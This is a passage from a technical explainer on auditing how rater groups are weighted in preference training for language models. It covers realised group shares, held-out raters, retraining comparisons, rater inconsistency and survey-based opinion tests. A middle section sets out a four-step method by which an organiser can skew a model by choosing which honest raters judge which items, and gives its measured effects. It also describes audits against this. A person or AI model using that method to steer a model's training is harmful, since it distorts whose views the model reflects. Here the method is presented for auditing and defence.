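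| Random dictatorship | Lies don't pay if weights are fixed in advance | Raises the liar's chance of deciding if weights differ by group | Influence grows with numbers, up to any group limit | Little effect if each choice is between two answers |
| Median of raters | Gain shrinks as each rater judges more comparisons | No effect unless the median uses group weights | Can shift the median if numerous enough | Little effect if the features capture preferences well |
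| Proportional policy | A group's size and its answer's wider support limit the gain | No effect unless votes have group weights | Frequency grows with numbers | Can raise an answer's total frequency |
| Group-aware consensus | Insincere opposition can block a statement | People can join a group by voting like its members | Most effective in a small opinion group | Copies can pass together |
| Similarity-weighted reward model | Some lies still pay | No effect unless judgments have group weights | Influence grows with numbers | Little effect if the similarity measure recognises them |

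## Auditing the process and the model

The weights a developer publishes may not match the influence each group had on the model. Quality filters remove some judgments, averaging within batches evens out the weights, and the weights can lose their effect on a large network. An audit therefore has to trace each group's influence from the record of who judged what to the behaviour of the finished model. Starting with the records makes sense because an error there makes later tests hard to interpret.

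### Each group's share of the training signal

Developers should measure each group's weight during training, after all filtering and clipping. For every update, they can divide each comparison's weight by the total weight of its batch, then add up these fractions by group over the whole run. Suppose the plan in the running example gives B 40% of the weight, but a quality filter then removes 10% of A's judgments and 30% of B's. B's realised share is

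(0.40 × 0.70) / (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.70) = 34%.

If the filter removes supporters of X and Y equally often within each group, measured support for X rises from 47% to 49.6%. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy would produce X 46% of the time instead of 23%.

Developers should repeat the calculation for each topic, because the total can be correct even when there are gaps on particular topics. They should also record the largest share that any one person holds.

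### Agreement with held-out raters

To find out what the model learned, developers need judgments from people who took no part in training. Testing on held-out comparisons from the training raters isn't enough, because a model can learn the habits of individual raters. Developers may need to oversample small groups here too, so that each has enough held-out raters for a separate estimate.

For a choice between two answers, agreement is how often the model gives the answer that a rater prefers. For answers on a scale, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, use

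agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / (number of possible answers),

averaged over the questions and then over the people in a group. If a person answers 2 and the model answers 4 on a five-point scale, the agreement is 0.6.

Developers should compare each group's result with the best any single answer could achieve for that group. In the running example, with population weights and β at 0.1, A's 42% is 23 points short of its best possible score and B's 66% is 14 points short.

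Group averages can also hide minority views. B's 66% includes X supporters who get their preferred answer only 23% of the time. To find such people, a developer can use half the prompts to identify raters who judge alike, then measure agreement with them on the other half. Using the same judgments for both steps would exaggerate the differences between opinion groups.

Simulated people can't replace held-out raters. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol answer five Pew survey questions as 256 different Americans. On three of the questions, 97% to 100% of the simulated people took the same side.

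### Predicted and actual splits on contested items

Weights matter most on questions that divide people, but an overall score mostly reflects questions on which they agree. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared crowd workers with screened experts who had judged the same pairs of answers in the MultiPref dataset. On the 2,885 pairs where each pool agreed internally, the two pools chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet Jha got the same ranking of six models with either pool's judgments.

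Part of the 9.2% is probably chance, because each pool had only two raters per pair. But Jha's result shows that a stable ranking is weak evidence that the choice of raters made no difference. Jha estimates that differences of the same size would have an 86% chance of reordering a ranking of ten models.

For contested items, developers should compare the support that the reward model predicts for each answer with the weighted support among held-out raters. Three raters per item are far too few for this. If opinion is evenly divided, even a perfect prediction of 50% will typically differ from the observed share by 29 points with three raters, 11 points with 20 and 5 points with 100. It is better to collect many judgments on each of a few dozen contested items than three on each of thousands.

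Developers can also use the predictions to work out which weights the model effectively learned. If A's weight is w, support for X is 0.20 + 0.45w. A reward model that predicts 52% therefore behaves as if w were

(0.52 − 0.20) / 0.45 = 71%,

although the developer intended 60%. A single pair could mislead, because training on other prompts affects the prediction too. The developer should look for the value of w that best fits the predictions across many pairs on which A and B differ.

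A reward model can pass this test and still lead to a policy that exaggerates the majority's lead, so developers should also check how often the finished model gives each answer. This matters most for what *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as the population does.

### Retraining under other defensible weights

To find out which behaviours depend on the weights, developers have to retrain the model with different ones. They should choose reasonably defensible weights, such as equal weight per person, equal weight per group and weight by use. In the running example, the model gives X 23%, 5% and 82% of the time under these weights, respectively. But suppose 80% of A and 70% of B prefer another answer, V, to its alternative. Support for V is then between 75% and 77.5% under all three sets of weights, and the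 model nearly always gives it. Public debate about the weights should therefore concentrate on questions like the one X answers.

Training runs also differ by chance. Developers should start compared runs from the same initial state, keep the order of the data as similar as possible, and repeat the comparison with several random seeds. A difference between group weightings matters only if it is larger than the differences between seeds.

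A developer testing different weights should also keep the rest of the method fixed. Ali and colleagues found that training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on yes-or-no ratings, and that DPO reduced it about eight times as much as Group Relative Policy Optimization. A developer who changed the method and the weights together could easily mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

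Developers often use a language model to compare the retrained versions, but these judges have their own biases. Jha tested three, and all agreed with the crowd workers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. They also reversed 24% to 45% of their choices when Jha swapped the order of the two answers. At a minimum, developers should run every comparison in both orders and have held-out raters check a sample.

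### How task assignment can steer a model

A project can meet every quota and still produce a skewed model, because raters within a group differ. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies an organiser who decides which rater judges which item. The organiser can't change anyone's answers, the number of items each person judges, the number of raters per item or any required mix of groups among those raters. All the raters answer honestly rather than strategically.

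Suppose Alice calls 60% of answers about health unsafe but only 20% of answers about politics, and Bob does the opposite. They belong to the same demographic group, and each judges one answer. If Alice judges the politics answer and Bob judges the health answer, each answer has a 20% chance of being labelled unsafe. If they swap, that chance rises to 60%, even though one person from the same group still judges each answer.

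The organiser in the study works in four steps:

1. Use past judgments to predict how people in general would judge each new item.
2. Adjust the prediction for each person, according to how that person's past judgments of similar items differed from the general prediction.
3. Choose the assignment with the highest total of predicted scores that satisfies all the fixed counts, or the lowest total to push the model the other way.
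4. Collect the honest judgments and train a model on the average for each item.

The organiser gains only from the way people's judgments vary with the subject, so choosing harsh raters isn't enough. Someone who is ten points harsher than average on everything adds the same amount of harshness to the total under every assignment, because they judge the same number of items each time.

Liu and colleagues tested this on datasets in which many people had already judged the same items. They revealed only the judgments that an assignment selected and trained a model on those. One dataset, DICES, contains judgments about the safety of chatbot conversations. In two splits of its 350-item version, 104 people each judged three of 104 training items, and each item had a fixed number of raters of each gender. The 990-item version involved 144 people, with quotas for gender and location. In the Road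 dataset, 48 people rated how hazardous short driving videos looked, and there were no demographic quotas.

The table shows how steering changed the share of new items that the trained models flagged as unsafe or highly hazardous, compared with the average of several assignments that ignored past judgments.

| Test | Direction | Change in flags (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
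| DICES-350, first split | Up | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| DICES-350, second split | Up | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| DICES-990, 432 judgments | Up | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| DICES-990, 1,296 judgments | Up | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |
| Road | Up | +12.5 | 8.6 to 16.9 |
| Road | Down | −9.5 | −13.7 to −6.0 |

The 63-point change is exceptional. The second split involved the same number of people and judgments but changed flags by only five points, with an interval that barely excludes zero. Part of the difference may come from the threshold for a flag, since similar changes in scores can push many items across it or very few. Another language model, Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern, with changes of 37 and 2.4 points.

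The largest DICES test is inconclusive because its interval includes zero. An earlier comparison with only two neutral assignments gave an estimate of −5.5 points. The Road results are more consistent. Steering moved the average predicted rating up by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale (2.4 to 4.9) or down by 3.5 (2.6 to 4.4). Doubling the number of raters per video to six did not prevent these shifts.

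Steering usually made the models less accurate. On DICES-990, the chance that a model scored a random unsafe item above a random safe one fell by about six percentage points in the smaller test and five in the larger one. On Road, upward steering raised the mean squared error by 16%, leaving the model barely better than one that gives every video the average past rating. Downward steering raised the error by only 1%, so a routine accuracy check could easily miss the steering.

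The organiser needs to know how each person judged particular kinds of content. The Road models steered upward and downward differed by an average of 2.3 points with 16 past ratings per person and 7.0 points with 288. When the researchers kept each person's record but shuffled which videos it referred to, the difference almost disappeared.

Fixing some assignments in advance limits the steering. In one test, a rule that didn't use any judgments set half of the rater-video pairings, and the organiser chose the rest. The gap between the two steered models fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, a reduction of 4.3 (3.5 to 5.1), without losing any judgments. The proportional reduction was similar with a second type of image model. The remedy is partial, and Liu and colleagues tested it only on Road. Fixing how many items each person judged from each subject area also helped on Road but didn't clearly help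 on DICES.

Liu and colleagues also prove that an organiser can reverse a majority by choosing who judges which comparison, even if everyone answers honestly. In one case, 27 people split 15 to 12 in the same direction on each of three comparisons, and each person judges two of the three. Every comparison gets 18 answers, and the organiser can assign people so that all three majorities are reversed by ten votes to eight. If the margin among all 27 people is at least nine votes, no assignment of 18 people to that comparison can reverse it.

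An auditor needs the rule that matched raters to items and a record of what the organiser knew when assigning them. With the raters' past judgments, the auditor can generate thousands of random assignments that meet the same quotas, then check whether the real one put unusually harsh or lenient raters on particular subjects. This check requires an identifier that links each rater's judgments. But someone could use those linked histories to steer the results by choosing who rates which items, so the people who schedule the work shouldn't have access to them.

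### Whether recorded disagreement is real

An audit by group can mislead if many of the recorded preferences are unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings that the same person gave to two very similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found that 20% of such pairs were inconsistent in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One PRISM rater gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

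The researchers classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical PRISM exchanges by their likely cause. In 25 cases, the content gave people little to have an opinion about, and in 14, they could reasonably judge it from more than one angle. Four looked like misreadings and one like a real but unsettled opinion. These cases can't be used to estimate how much of PRISM is noise, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

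Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency among the 100 PluriHarms raters. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore have little effect on each group's share of that dataset, though the researchers couldn't rule out small differences. It would still change the overall harm ratings, because the less consistent raters tended to rate content as less harmful.

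Developers can measure inconsistency by repeating a few items. In the earlier example of careless raters, half of B chose at random, which raised measured support for X in B from 20% to 35%. If everyone else is perfectly consistent, 25% of B's repeated answers will differ, because random choices differ half the time. The share of random raters is then twice 25%, or 50%, and support among the rest is

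(0.35 − 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.50 = 20%.

Repeating items can't show whether raters understand a question differently. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "supportive" will both look consistent. To find such differences, developers have to ask a sample of raters to explain their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting by consistency produces better reward models.

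### Prompts with several acceptable answers

A forced choice can make people look more divided than they are. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or unacceptable. Three people judged the answers to each of the 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. The paper's example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed from Malaya and other territories.

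The 79% is weak evidence that different answers appeal to people from different backgrounds. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each acceptance were an independent event with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have two or more answers with majority approval. The study does show that people often accept several answers.

In the running example, 47% of the population prefer X. If half of the people who prefer Y would also accept X, then 73.5% of the population can accept X, but asking raters only to choose between the two answers would not show this. A minority that prefers X but accepts Y also loses much less than one that finds Y unacceptable. Developers should therefore ask held-out raters which answers they find acceptable as well as which they prefer.

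### Majority labels at a contested boundary

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what happens when training hides disagreement. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three raters. Raters disagreed on nearly half of the posts. For 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only on whether the post was hateful or offensive.

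The researchers trained three versions of the language model BERT. The table shows how often each version matched the majority label and how confident it was, on average, when it was wrong about a post on the boundary between hateful and offensive.

| Training labels | Unanimous posts | Disputed posts | Confidence in boundary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of votes for each label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
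| Each rater's own labels, with predictions averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

The gap of 22 to 28 points is partly due to the test. On a post that splits the raters two to one, the average panel member matches the majority label only 67% of the time. The confidence figures are more useful because they show that training on majority labels made the model much surer of its errors. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy, which was about 69% for all three versions, would miss this.

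Three raters per post are too few to show how divided the wider population is. If 60% of people would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive, three randomly chosen raters will produce an "offensive" majority 35% of the time. A dissenting rater may also have misread the post. The raters highlighted the words that justified their labels, and 73% of the pairs who disagreed at the boundary highlighted substantially overlapping words. This suggests that many raters read the post carefully but drew the line in different places. HateXplain has no information about the raters' backgrounds, so it can't show whether the line varies between groups.

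### Whose opinions current models reflect

Outsiders rarely have a developer's training records, but they can test the finished model. In 2023, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* introduced a method for comparing a model's answers to multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys with the answers given by different groups.

In an August 2026 study, Wightman and colleagues applied this approach to ten model configurations, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries from the European Social Survey. The models' answers were closer to those of people who were richer, better educated or less religious. Among social groups, agreement was lowest with Muslims, at 0.035 below average on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was larger, at 0.09, or a little under half a step on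 a five-point question. Reweighting the countries to give them similar social compositions barely reduced the differences between them.

These scores favour models that choose the middle of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 5, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.76, while one that always answers 1 scores 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall agreement, 0.745, and also tended to choose the midpoint. Group averages also hide a lot of variation. Country and 15 social traits together explained between 28% and 43% of the differences in individual agreement, depending on the model.

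Reward models can show a different pattern. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven older open reward models, including Starling, UltraRM and three from OpenAssistant, on American survey questions. The order of groups by agreement was broadly similar across the models, which agreed most with people from the South who had less formal education. The populations and measures differ from those in the European study, but the contrast is a reason to test the reward model and the finished model separately.

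The wording of the task matters too. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a June 2026 Washington Post test in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) instead tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.3, on realistic writing tasks about 107 issues in the September 2026 Swedish election. All six were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties in their distance from the models weren't statistically significant. Grok differed most from the other models, on topics such as migration and crime.

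*Clash of Languages* (November 2026) reports that the position models treat as politically neutral depends on the language of the prompt, and that the gap between two languages can reverse from one topic to another. Wightman and colleagues asked all their questions in English, so their results may not hold for prompts in Bulgarian.

Tests like these can identify groups that a model serves badly, but they can't show that the rater weights are responsible. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a model's stance may also come from its safety policies, system instructions or training text. Suppose the starting model in the running example produces X 80% of the time instead of 50%. With correct population weights and β at 0.1, the trained policy still produces X 55% of the time, although most people prefer Y. An outsider might conclude that group A had too much weight. To test that, an auditor has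 to put the same questions to two versions of the model that differ only in the rater weights used to train them.
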